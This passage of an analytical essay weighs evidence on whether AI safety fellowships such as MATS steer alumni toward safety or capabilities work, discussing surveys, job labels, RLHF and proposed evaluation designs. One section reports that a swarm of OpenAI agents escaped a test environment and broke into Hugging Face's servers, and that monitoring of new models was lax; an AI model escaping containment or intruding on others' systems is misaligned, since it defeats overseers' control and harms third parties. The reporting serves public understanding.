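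A coding error is by far the most likely explanation. The commentary and the counts also disagree elsewhere: the commentary ranks connections and credentials above skills as the programme's main benefits, but skills were mentioned most often, 32 times. The frontier-lab column is therefore not good evidence that MATS supplies staff to the labs. The safety column is only slightly more reliable, because MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound.

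### Alumni of other fellowships

The largest dataset from outside MATS is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. Of these, 218 were from MATS and 118 from GovAI, and the others were from ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

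Clay produced that figure quickly, extracting the data with AI tools and using personal judgement to decide who counted. When asked for a definition, Clay admitted to "eyeballing it a bit" and called the result a rough direction. The profiles cover at most about half of all alumni, because many people don't list their fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who have left the field may be less likely to list it, which would push the safety share up. The sample also includes people who were still on a fellowship, who look like safety workers by default.

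Some alumni who appear to have jobs in safety may be in further training. In Clay's data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship. The share was 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, and 7% for MATS. A snapshot of alumni roles can count these people as successes while they are between two temporary positions.

When a reader asked how many alumni work at frontier labs and in which roles, Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. This estimate reflects where alumni work more than what they do. It includes policy staff, lawyers and recruiters, as well as safety researchers whose profiles give only a vague job title. It misses capabilities work at start-ups, universities and large technology companies that don't train frontier models.

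The mix of fellowships also lowers the figure. GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which supplied about a third of the profiles, train people for policy, governance or journalism, and few of their alumni could join a pretraining team. If none of the roughly 30 people came from these four, the share among the remaining fellowships would be closer to 7%.

Individual programmes publish figures of their own, usually with less detail than MATS:

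- LASR Labs, a research programme in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. "Gone on to" would include a person who spent six months at a non-profit and then left for a lab's product team.
- Talos, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, gives a figure of 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations.
- BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, and doesn't define the term.

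BlueDot used a more careful method for its 2022 course. It looked up all 342 alumni online as well as surveying them, which makes non-response much less of a problem, and found that 37% worked roughly full-time on AI safety. One would also expect a lower share from a part-time course, which people can take out of curiosity, and this lower share is a reason not to apply the fellowships' 80% to the whole pipeline.

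Frontier labs run fellowships too. According to the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic has one for people making a mid-career change. Clay's sample does not include it. A fellow who stayed on at Anthropic would not necessarily work on capabilities, since the company also has safety teams.

### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main figures. The capabilities share from MATS's career data is calculated using the 8:1 ratio and a safety share of 80%.

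| Dataset | Sample | Response rate or coverage | What counts as safety work | Safety share | Capabilities share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 alumni of the first four programmes | 46% | Alignment or control job, or independent alignment research, by the respondent's own description | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS, 2024 extension | Cohort of 36 | – | Full-time AI safety work | 61%, plus 22% doing some | – |
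| MATS, 2025 survey | 106 alumni, many of them recent | About 27% | Work at an AI safety organisation | 95% in the table, 50–80%+ in the commentary | No usable figure |
| MATS, 2025 announcement | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | – | Work on AI safety or security | 80% | – |
| MATS career data, as a commenter reported them | MATS alumni | – | A safety job | About 80% | About 10% |
| Clay | 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships | At most about half | Clay's judgement | About 80% | 4.5% (any frontier-lab job outside a safety team) |
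| LASR Labs | Alumni | – | Has gone on to work in AI safety or security | 90% | – |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 alumni | All looked up online | Roughly full-time AI safety work | 37% | – |

The three capabilities figures, 1.4%, 4.5% and about 10%, seem to contradict one another, but all of them could be correct.

Clay's figure of 4.5% could be consistent with 10% of MATS alumni doing capabilities work. Suppose that 22 of the 218 MATS alumni in Clay's sample do such work, 15 at frontier labs and seven at other companies. Clay's method counts only the 15 at frontier labs. Suppose also that 14 of the 429 people from the other fellowships have jobs at frontier labs outside the safety teams, some of them in policy. Clay's count would then be 29 people, or 4.5% of 647. Apart from the sample sizes and the total, these numbers are invented, but they are plausible.

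The 1.4% is harder to explain, because non-response could account for all of it only if capabilities workers were very reluctant to answer. Timing probably explains part of it. The 2024 survey reached people who had left MATS between roughly one and two years earlier, when nearly a third of respondents were still doing independent research. Many of them would eventually have needed a salary, and frontier AI companies were hiring, growing two- to threefold a year according to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. The newer figure also includes later cohorts, who entered a different job market.

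Different definitions can explain the rest of the gap. The person at Anthropic who worked on both alignment and pretraining might be listed as a safety researcher in one dataset, a capabilities researcher in another and both in a third. Surveys record the label people give themselves, but anyone compiling career data from public profiles has to assign one, and may classify an engineer with an unclear title as working on capabilities.

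About 10% is the most sensible starting point in the net-effect formula for a technical fellowship like MATS. It is the most recent of the three figures and depends least on who chose to reply, though the headcounts behind it are badly needed. A pooled figure such as Clay's suits a funder who supports both governance and technical fellowships. The 1.4% is too fragile for either purpose because one more respondent would have doubled it.

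With about 80% of alumni in safety, the ratio of safety to capabilities workers is 56:1 in the 2024 survey, 18:1 in Clay's data and 8:1 in the career data. At Kidd's lower exchange rate, the break-even ratio is 1:5, or one safety worker for every five capabilities workers. The uncertainty about where alumni end up is therefore large in relative terms, but small compared with the uncertainty about what each job is worth.

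### Founders and people who move later

Counting each alumnus as one worker understates the effect of founders. By MATS's count, 10% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded an active start-up in AI safety or security. The best known is Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A founder who hires twenty people can do far more good or harm than a single worker, and the company's description may not make clear which.

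Kidd and a critic disagreed under *AI safety undervalues founders* about where new founders would end up. The critic expected that young people urged to start AI safety companies would mostly build practice tasks loosely related to safety and sell them to big labs, which use such tasks to train their models. Kidd knew of two such start-ups from the AI safety community, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count is reassuring, but it doesn't account for the size of the organisations, and one successful supplier to the labs could outweigh dozens of small non-profits.

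Alumni may also change jobs after they are surveyed. One respondent in MATS's 2024 survey was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic and hoped to do useful research and gain engineering experience at a frontier lab. That experience would be valuable on almost any team in the company. Suppose a programme starts with 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, and each year 3% of those in safety move to capabilities. After five years, 69 are in safety and 21 in capabilities, so the ratio has fallen from 8:1 to a little over 3:1. Moves from capabilities to safety would slow or reverse the fall. Clay says the LinkedIn data could show what share of alumni are still in safety one, two and three years after a fellowship.

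## Which jobs and research count as capabilities work

Following alumni for several years would not show how many leave safety work unless everyone agreed on which jobs count as safety work. A job can be both safety and capabilities work, but surveys and spreadsheets usually list each person under only one.

A lenient definition counts a job as safety work if its main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, while a strict one counts a job as capabilities work if it makes a lab's models noticeably more powerful or easier to sell, whatever the employee intends.

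### Five jobs, two sets of labels

A model that gets better at predicting text during pretraining becomes more capable at nearly everything, so both classifiers count pretraining as capabilities work. The lenient one might make an exception for someone who filters the training text to remove instructions for growing pathogens.

After pretraining, a lab uses post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant. One team may teach the model to write software, to admit ignorance and to refuse to help build a bomb. The lenient classifier would split the team's work by task. The strict one would count all of it as capabilities, because customers pay more for a model that behaves well. Even a full job advert may not show which category a role belongs in. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, objected to several lab vacancies on the 80,000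 Hours job board. The organisation removed one, for a software engineer on a human-data team, because the role looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original posting.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, such as which internal patterns appear when a model is about to lie. The lenient classifier counts this as safety work wherever it is done. Ellen argues that techniques for inspecting models also help engineers build and sell more general systems. A strict classifier who agrees would count interpretability at a frontier lab as capabilities work.

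Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models that other organisations have built. Both classifiers would normally call this safety work. An even stricter critic could object that a reassuring test result helps a company release its model, which is Dai's argument about legible problems.

The last job is at a start-up that sells training environments to labs. These are automatically scored practice tasks for models, such as reconciling a set of accounts on a simulated office computer. Both classifiers would count most of this as capabilities work, though the lenient one would not count a firm whose environments teach models not to cheat.

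| Job | Strict label | Lenient label |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Capabilities | Capabilities, with rare exceptions |
| Post-training | Capabilities | Depends on the task |
| Interpretability at a frontier lab | Capabilities | Safety |
| Outside evaluation | Safety | Safety |
| Start-up selling training environments | Capabilities | Capabilities, unless the tasks teach safe behaviour |

A hypothetical programme shows how much the labels matter. Of its 90 alumni, 5 work in pretraining, 15 in post-training, 15 in interpretability at labs, 20 in outside evaluation, 5 at environment start-ups and 30 in research that both classifiers count as safety. The strict classifier puts 50 people in safety and 40 in capabilities. If 10 of the post-training staff work mainly on honesty and refusals, the lenient classifier puts 75 in safety and 15 in capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities staff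 is therefore 1.25:1 under the strict classifier and 5:1 under the lenient one.

If we don't correct for additionality or replaceability, the two classifiers disagree about whether the programme does more good than harm only when the exchange rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. Kidd's estimate was 5 to 10, so a critic who accepts anything close to it can't make the case against the programme just by changing how work is classified.

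A critic who uses the strict labels should also lower the estimate of harm per person, because the capabilities column then includes interpretability researchers, who presumably do less than pretraining engineers to speed up AI. Applying a pretraining engineer's harm to everyone in the column would count the same criticism twice.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety research can also have effects very different from those intended. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the first model, by trial and error, to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as being helpful without being rude.

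Paul Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and he later ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team. According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he regarded RLHF as a "basic solution" that would free researchers to work on harder alignment problems.

RLHF's commercial value became clear a few years later. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* argued that even readers who cared only about capabilities should take an interest, because OpenAI's new model performed as well as one with about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). OpenAI then used RLHF in ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of launch.

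Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, stood by the work he had done on the method between 2017 and 2020. His defence has several parts:

- RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at that point, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.
- It would matter more later, but by then somebody else would have developed it.
- Safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI, so one should expect them to cause only a small part of its progress.

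He didn't claim that all research on RLHF is good, and said that alignment research should address real alignment problems.

A critic in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found the first point baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. A defender noted that $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the critic's own estimate of total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion. The defender thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

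The critic replied that this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most, and guessed that it sped up AGI's arrival three to five times as much. Multiplying the defender's estimate of one or two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The critic also saw a smaller chance that ChatGPT had set off a far more dangerous race between companies, which the multiplier doesn't account for. The two sides were much closer on the size of the typical effect than their tone suggested, but they disagreed more about the worst case.

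They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on demonstrations and highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. The defender had seen direct comparisons that showed a modest improvement. One user who had tested the earlier model found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. The two models may have differed in other ways, so neither observation shows how much RLHF contributed.

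The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a product that nobody could have sold for long. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The example is suggestive, but it is only one product and relies on that guess.

Whether somebody else would have developed RLHF matters more. The defender thought that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have dropped the idea if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI.

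Another commenter thought the defence undermined itself, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no good either. The reply was that most science matters mainly because it makes things happen sooner or in a different way. But that reasoning applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because if alignment researchers gained from having the method early, so did the companies.

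Kidd looked back on the dispute in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around the start of 2026. He was "50-50" on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. He said the idea was already circulating, and the safety field was so small that another year or two before ChatGPT would have produced little extra safety research. He also thought that some essential work, such as most research on AI control, needed more capable models.

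Kidd's general position was that "all safety work is capabilities work". He objected to the common analogy in which capabilities researchers build an aeroplane's engine and safety researchers do the steering, because once passengers trust the plane to land where they want, they board it and ask for a faster engine. The only way he could imagine to avoid this was a secret laboratory with enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff that released nothing until the end, which he thought would be very difficult to achieve.

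If every safety project advances capabilities a little, classifying projects by whether they do so doesn't distinguish between them. But they differ enormously in how much they advance capabilities. Kidd allowed that some safety research may advance capabilities more than it needs to, and RLHF plainly did more for OpenAI's sales than a new test for deception would have. His slogan therefore doesn't help a programme like his decide which projects to support.

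### Should safety researchers work at the labs?

The hardest cases for the strict classifier are people on the labs' own safety teams, where programmes send many of their graduates. One argument for sending them there is that a lab's employees can study a model before its release, using details of its training that outsiders never see. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at OpenAI on why it had become harder to monitor the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") of the company's newest class of models. An outsider could have noticed the problem but would have struggled to trace it to a cause in the training.

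Kidd gives a more limited version of this argument. He says researchers outside the labs do excellent interpretability work on openly available models, because these are now as capable as the best models were a short time ago. Research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one benefits more from access to frontier models, since some failures may appear only in them. On this view, the case for joining a lab depends on the research topic, and a student who wants to do interpretability has less need to join one than people often assume.

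The other argument is that safety staff can influence a lab from inside. They can object to a release, design the tests a model must pass or persuade colleagues who would ignore an outsider. Some people think it is worth having them at the labs even if they can't change anything, because they learn what is going on and can use that knowledge later. Benjamin Hilton, replying to Ellen for 80,000 Hours, said that working at a lab could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role outside safety.

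Ellen thinks technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do harm on average. One reason Ellen gives is that they can't catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world while the researchers look for general ways to contain them. Ellen also expects the researchers' techniques to help the companies sell products, and their findings about dangerous capabilities to give colleagues ideas for new capabilities.

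The first of these reasons, if true, makes most technical safety research useless wherever people do it, so it isn't an objection to working at labs in particular. The point about giving colleagues ideas seems weak, because lab engineers already look for new capabilities all day. The commercial point is stronger. Safety staff can also make a company look more careful than it is, which might reassure regulators who should be worried.

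Oliver Habryka, who helped close the Lightcone offices, would sort programmes by the incentives people face where they end up. He asks whether a programme mostly moves people into positions where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some check on whether their beliefs are accurate. He called this his best short version and said his full judgement was more complicated.

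The test avoids arguments about individual research projects. A lab's interpretability researcher fails it even if the research is harmless, because their salary, shares and promotion all depend on a company that wants better models. Outside the labs, a fellowship that places ambitious people in powerful government posts could fail on the second count, although those people may end up regulating AI. Outside evaluators don't pass automatically either, since many need the labs' permission to see the models they test.

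The test can't measure how strongly incentives act on a particular person. Some employees give up a great deal to oppose their employer. Habryka is concerned with what happens to the average recruit over several years, which the career data described earlier are too coarse to show.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in 2026 offers some evidence about influence from the inside. In July the company disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Korbak, who was METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

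OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

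The researchers tell it differently. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had kept to the company's norms as these stood at the time:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, and the internal rules for the investigation were still being written while he did it.
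- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter says that senior people knew of this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

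A detail in later reports may favour the company. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages are common among people who value privacy, but they make it impossible to check that denial from the phones alone.

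People outside the dispute cannot yet tell which account is right. If OpenAI's account is correct, the case mainly shows that safety staff must keep their employer's secrets, which they knew when they joined. If the researchers are correct, staff can lose their jobs for working with outsiders in ways that their managers had accepted a month earlier. On either account, the company decides how much influence its safety staff have and can end it quickly.

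The three had nonetheless achieved things at OpenAI. By their own account, Korbak co-wrote its safety strategy and Wang co-led its programme of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Wang also coined the term "pacing", which was later used in a petition signed by 394 employees. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The letter urges OpenAI to keep that promise and says its authors feared the company would use the dismissals to end or narrow METR's work.

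The three also had some influence before they joined. While working elsewhere, they had started a position paper on monitoring chains of thought, with contributors from across the industry. This weakens the claim that people need a job at a lab to shape what labs do, although the reputation it gave them may have made them more persuasive once they were inside.

An earlier episode is stronger evidence against the argument that safety-minded employees can influence labs from inside. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin takes this from a letter to Altman from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, which in turn cites *The New York Times*. If the report is accurate, the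 employees had the access that advocates of lab work hope for and saw the danger in time, but executives still put the release schedule first.

According to the same letter, OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Safety staff may have helped bring about the pause, but a public break-in and pressure from Congress would be enough to explain it. Programmes that send graduates to labs to gain influence should therefore expect less influence than the job descriptions suggest, particularly when a safety concern would delay a product.

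### Changing jobs and changing labels

The dismissed researchers' careers also show how work can be relabelled even when it hardly changes. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, the testing company that came out of MATS, and studied misaligned AI there before working on alignment evaluations at OpenAI. Under the lenient classification, these are two safety jobs in a row, but under the strict one, the change may count as a move from safety to capabilities. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025, so her move might also count as a loss to safety under the strict classification.

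People also move between labs and between kinds of work. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company. A survey would have counted him as a safety researcher in autumn 2024 but not the following spring. Moves within a lab are even harder to see, because someone who goes from an alignment team to a post-training team may keep the same job title and never update a public profile.

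Mechanize is the clearest case of founders who left a research organisation close to the safety field for capabilities work. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, announced the company in April 2025. Epoch is a non-profit that measures trends in AI, such as the growth in computing power used for training, and people in AI safety rely heavily on its figures. Much of its funding came from Coefficient Giving. Mechanize builds environments in which AI systems practise office and software work, and its stated goal is the full automation of the economy, so both classifiers would clearly count this as capabilities work.

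It is less clear that the founders changed sides. Epoch's job was to forecast AI, and not all of its staff shared the safety field's fears. Barnett had publicly disputed some of the more pessimistic arguments before he left. A lenient count in 2024 would have classed all of Epoch's employees as safety workers because of who funded and read their work. It would then have recorded three defections in 2025 that were partly errors in the 2024 count.

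That is little comfort to a funder, because money meant to reduce the risks of AI helped to pay for several years in which the founders learned in detail what today's models can't yet do, and that knowledge is useful for selling training tasks to labs. How much of Mechanize's work to count against the funding depends on whether the founders would have learned this anyway and whether the labs would have bought similar environments from another supplier.

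## What programmes change about people's careers

A fellowship that admits people already on their way to safety jobs will have excellent alumni figures even if it changes nobody's career. If 80 of its 100 alumni do safety work and 70 of them would have done so anyway, it has added only 10 safety workers, but its alumni figures count all 80. The net-effect formula accounts for this with a and b, the shares of safety and capabilities alumni, respectively, who would not be doing that work without the programme.

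### Four ways a career could have gone

If Hanna's fellowship had turned her down, she might have found a safety job anyway, taken a capabilities job, gone into another field such as finance, or started the same career a year or two later. The effect of admitting her depends on which of these would have happened.

| Without the programme | If she does safety work after it | If she does capabilities work after it |
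|---|---|---|
| Safety work | No change, apart from any gain in skill | Harmful twice over: one safety worker fewer, one capabilities worker more |
| Capabilities work | Good twice over: one safety worker more, one capabilities worker fewer | Little change, but harmful if the training makes her better at it |
| Another field | Good | Harmful |
| The same work, but later | Good for the time gained | Harmful for the time gained |

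The value of diverting someone from capabilities work depends on the exchange rate. If a lab would have replaced half of Hanna's work, then at Kidd's lower rate of 5, keeping her out of the lab is worth a tenth as much as her safety work. For a critic who thinks a capabilities worker does eight times as much harm as a safety worker does good, keeping her out is worth four times as much as her safety work. Those most worried about spillover therefore have the most reason to value a programme that recruits people who would otherwise become lab engineers, provided its fellows stay in safety.

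An earlier start matters more when less time is left before AI transforms the world. One extra year is a fifth of a useful career that lasts five years, but a thirtieth of one that lasts thirty. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, but he doesn't claim that its fellows would never have entered those careers without the programme.

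Several people have described careers that fit these patterns. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that he expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours helped change his plans. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks he would probably have reached AI governance eventually, but that a grant and the GovAI fellowship made him useful much sooner. A respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had left a job as a machine-learning engineer, which may have been capabilities work.

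### What people name as influences

80,000 Hours cites Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey as evidence that field-building works. In the survey, 60% of respondents named something the foundation had funded among their four main influences, writing their own answers instead of choosing from a list. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours itself (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%).

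Few respondents named research fellowships. Only six of the 329 named MATS, while 14 named the writing of the philosopher Peter Singer. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, so the low count doesn't show how much MATS influences careers today. But the 60% figure is evidence about student groups, careers advice and conferences, and gives little support for spending on fellowships.

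The foundation also chose whom to ask, and Bergal calls its 2023 selection ad hoc. More detail is available on a similar survey in 2020. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, invited 242 people, mostly ones whom its staff or advisers expected to have especially valuable careers, and offered each $200. Although the questions took two hours or more, 217 people answered. Some of the advisers worked at organisations the survey asked about, and leaders of those organisations, including 80,000 Hours, commented on the survey's design.

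A response rate of about 90% is excellent, but it can't correct for the bias created by inviting people because their careers had gone well. Suppose a student group leads ten members into safety work and five into capabilities work, and puts off another five who would otherwise have joined the field. A survey of people with promising safety careers would reach many of the ten, few of those doing capabilities work and none of the five who were put off. If all the respondents praised the group, its effect would look entirely positive.

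Even honest answers about influences don't establish whether people would have taken the same path without a programme. Hazell could list the GovAI fellowship among his top four influences and still believe that he would have entered the field without it.

### Before and after a course

According to BlueDot, 18 of the 342 participants in its 2022 course (5%) were working on AI safety when they were accepted. By early 2024, 123 were, which BlueDot reports as 37%, though it is closer to 36%. There was no control group, so the increase of 105 includes anyone who would have entered the field anyway. ChatGPT also came out during this period and drew many people's attention to AI.

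BlueDot itself did not credit the course with all 105. It went back to the application forms and found that 85 of these people had already said they wanted to work in AI safety. The remaining 20 had expressed no such plan, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Counting all 20 as added gives:

a = 20 ÷ 123 ≈ 16%

The course cost £440 per participant, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £7,500 for each of the 20, compared with £1,400 if the course had caused all 105 moves.

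The 16% makes the 10% that 80,000 Hours assumed for BlueDot look reasonable, but the 16% could still be too high or too low. Someone who wrote on a form that they wanted a safety career might never have acted on it without the course, while someone with no such plan might have become interested after trying ChatGPT. BlueDot kept no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so some of the 342 may have hardly taken the course. It published no comparison with the roughly 100 applicants it turned away, though it could have looked them up in the same way as its participants. It also didn't report how many participants had gone into capabilities work.

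Holton and Yagudin reached a similar figure for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, whose directors were former participants. The researchers traced 101 people from three camps and found 21 who had published nothing on AI beforehand but had since published something unrelated to their camp project. Eight of these had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and had plausibly changed course because of the camp. They made up 8% of those traced, or one in six of the 48 who had published on AI or AI safety.

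Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps, but only 24 replied. Four called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share is 4 out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin's final estimate was 5% to 10%.

For introductory programmes, a fair guess for a is about 15% to 20%, close to the invented 20% in the earlier example of 100 alumni. This guess rests on researchers' judgements about individual careers, since neither study had a comparison group. It is also not evidence about b. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp had no negative effects, so they did not look for anyone it had steered towards capabilities.

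### What MATS fellows think they would have done

MATS selects people who are further along than most students on an introductory course, so more of them might have reached the field without it. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, report what fellows expected to be doing that winter if MATS did not exist:

- 24% would have done alignment research alone, and 13% with a mentor.
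- 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.
- 13% would have taken classes.

One fellow mentioned a research engineering job at an AI lab but doubted that it was realistic. MATS found that 50% of fellows in the previous programme might otherwise have done independent research and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Some fellows chose more than one answer.

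Up to 37% of the winter fellows would therefore have been doing alignment research anyway. MATS asked them at the start, before they had much reason to feel grateful to the programme, so their answers are more trustworthy than those in an alumni survey. But the question covered only that winter. A fellow who would have spent it writing business software might have joined a safety organisation or a lab in the spring.

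The 2024 alumni survey asked about results instead. MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose each answer, and "possibly" can mean a one-in-ten chance. The question was also about publications, most often posts on the online forum LessWrong, and someone can publish less and still have the same career. The answers about timing are more informative, with 10% saying MATS brought their publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

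About 30% of respondents said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees this as a sign of selection, since people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. The inference is weak, because alumni already knew what the programme had been worth to them when they answered. Also, when Rocket and colleagues asked some alumni to explain the low figures they had given in an earlier survey, the alumni mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to return to, and the free housing and food.

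One respondent to the 2024 survey would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that this change was for the better. Another came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. A count of alumni in safety jobs would not show either of these effects.

### Skills, credentials and connections

When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from staff. MATS ranks connections and credentials above skills, which is right only if the CV, connections and references are counted together, since skills were the most common individual answer. Those three received 75 mentions in total, from fewer than 75 people because some gave several answers.

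A stronger CV also helps people get jobs outside the safety field. A recruiter who sees MATS on a CV knows that an experienced researcher chose the candidate from a large pool, which is as useful when hiring for pretraining as for safety. A mentor who works at a lab can recommend a former fellow to any colleague, including one who trains the next model. Research skills transfer too, but some, such as designing a test for deception, are more useful to a safety team.

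Connections can also keep people in safety work. One alumnus wrote in the 2024 survey that they would probably be less committed to a safety career without the community they had found at MATS. Fellows may become easier for a lab to recruit if they mostly meet lab staff, and harder if they mostly meet people outside the labs.

### Comparing applicants near the admission line

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside the field, checked 17 AI safety programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claims. ML4Good, which runs training camps and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment after reading Thomas-Walters's essay and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated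 MATS in detail several times but never released the results. He did not say whether Coefficient Giving had followed up rejected applicants.

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study, which would compare applicants who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be similar because scores are imprecise. In one set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher revisited earlier judgements of 60 junior researchers, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest had first been rated "below average". If the two groups of applicants later have different careers, the programme is the most likely cause.

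Programmes could start with past applicants, whose scores they already hold. Researchers can look up most applicants' careers on public profiles, provided the applicants consent or there is another legal basis for using their data. Thomas-Walters suggests recording who works full-time on AI safety after 18 months.

To measure spillover, a study would also have to record capabilities jobs, using both the strict and the lenient labels. It would have to follow people for perhaps five years, since some alumni move later. The person assigning the labels shouldn't know who was accepted. The researchers should also publish their definitions before seeing any results, as one commenter recommended, so that a programme can't quietly drop an unflattering result.

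Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off works only if that cut-off decides admission. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes a score that determined which 600 or so applicants reached the final stage in 2026, but only about 120 people then received offers. Most applicants just above the cut-off were also rejected, so comparing them with those just below it would reveal little about the programme's effect. It would be better to compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones they turned down.

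### How many applicants the study would need

The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of accepted applicants who end up in a given kind of work, and p₂ is the share of near-misses who do. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when there is none. The shares below are invented, except for the 10%, which matches the share working on capabilities in MATS's career data.

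| Outcome | Near-misses | Accepted | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 60% | 80% | About 80 |
| Capabilities work | 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| Capabilities work | 8% | 10% | About 3,200 |

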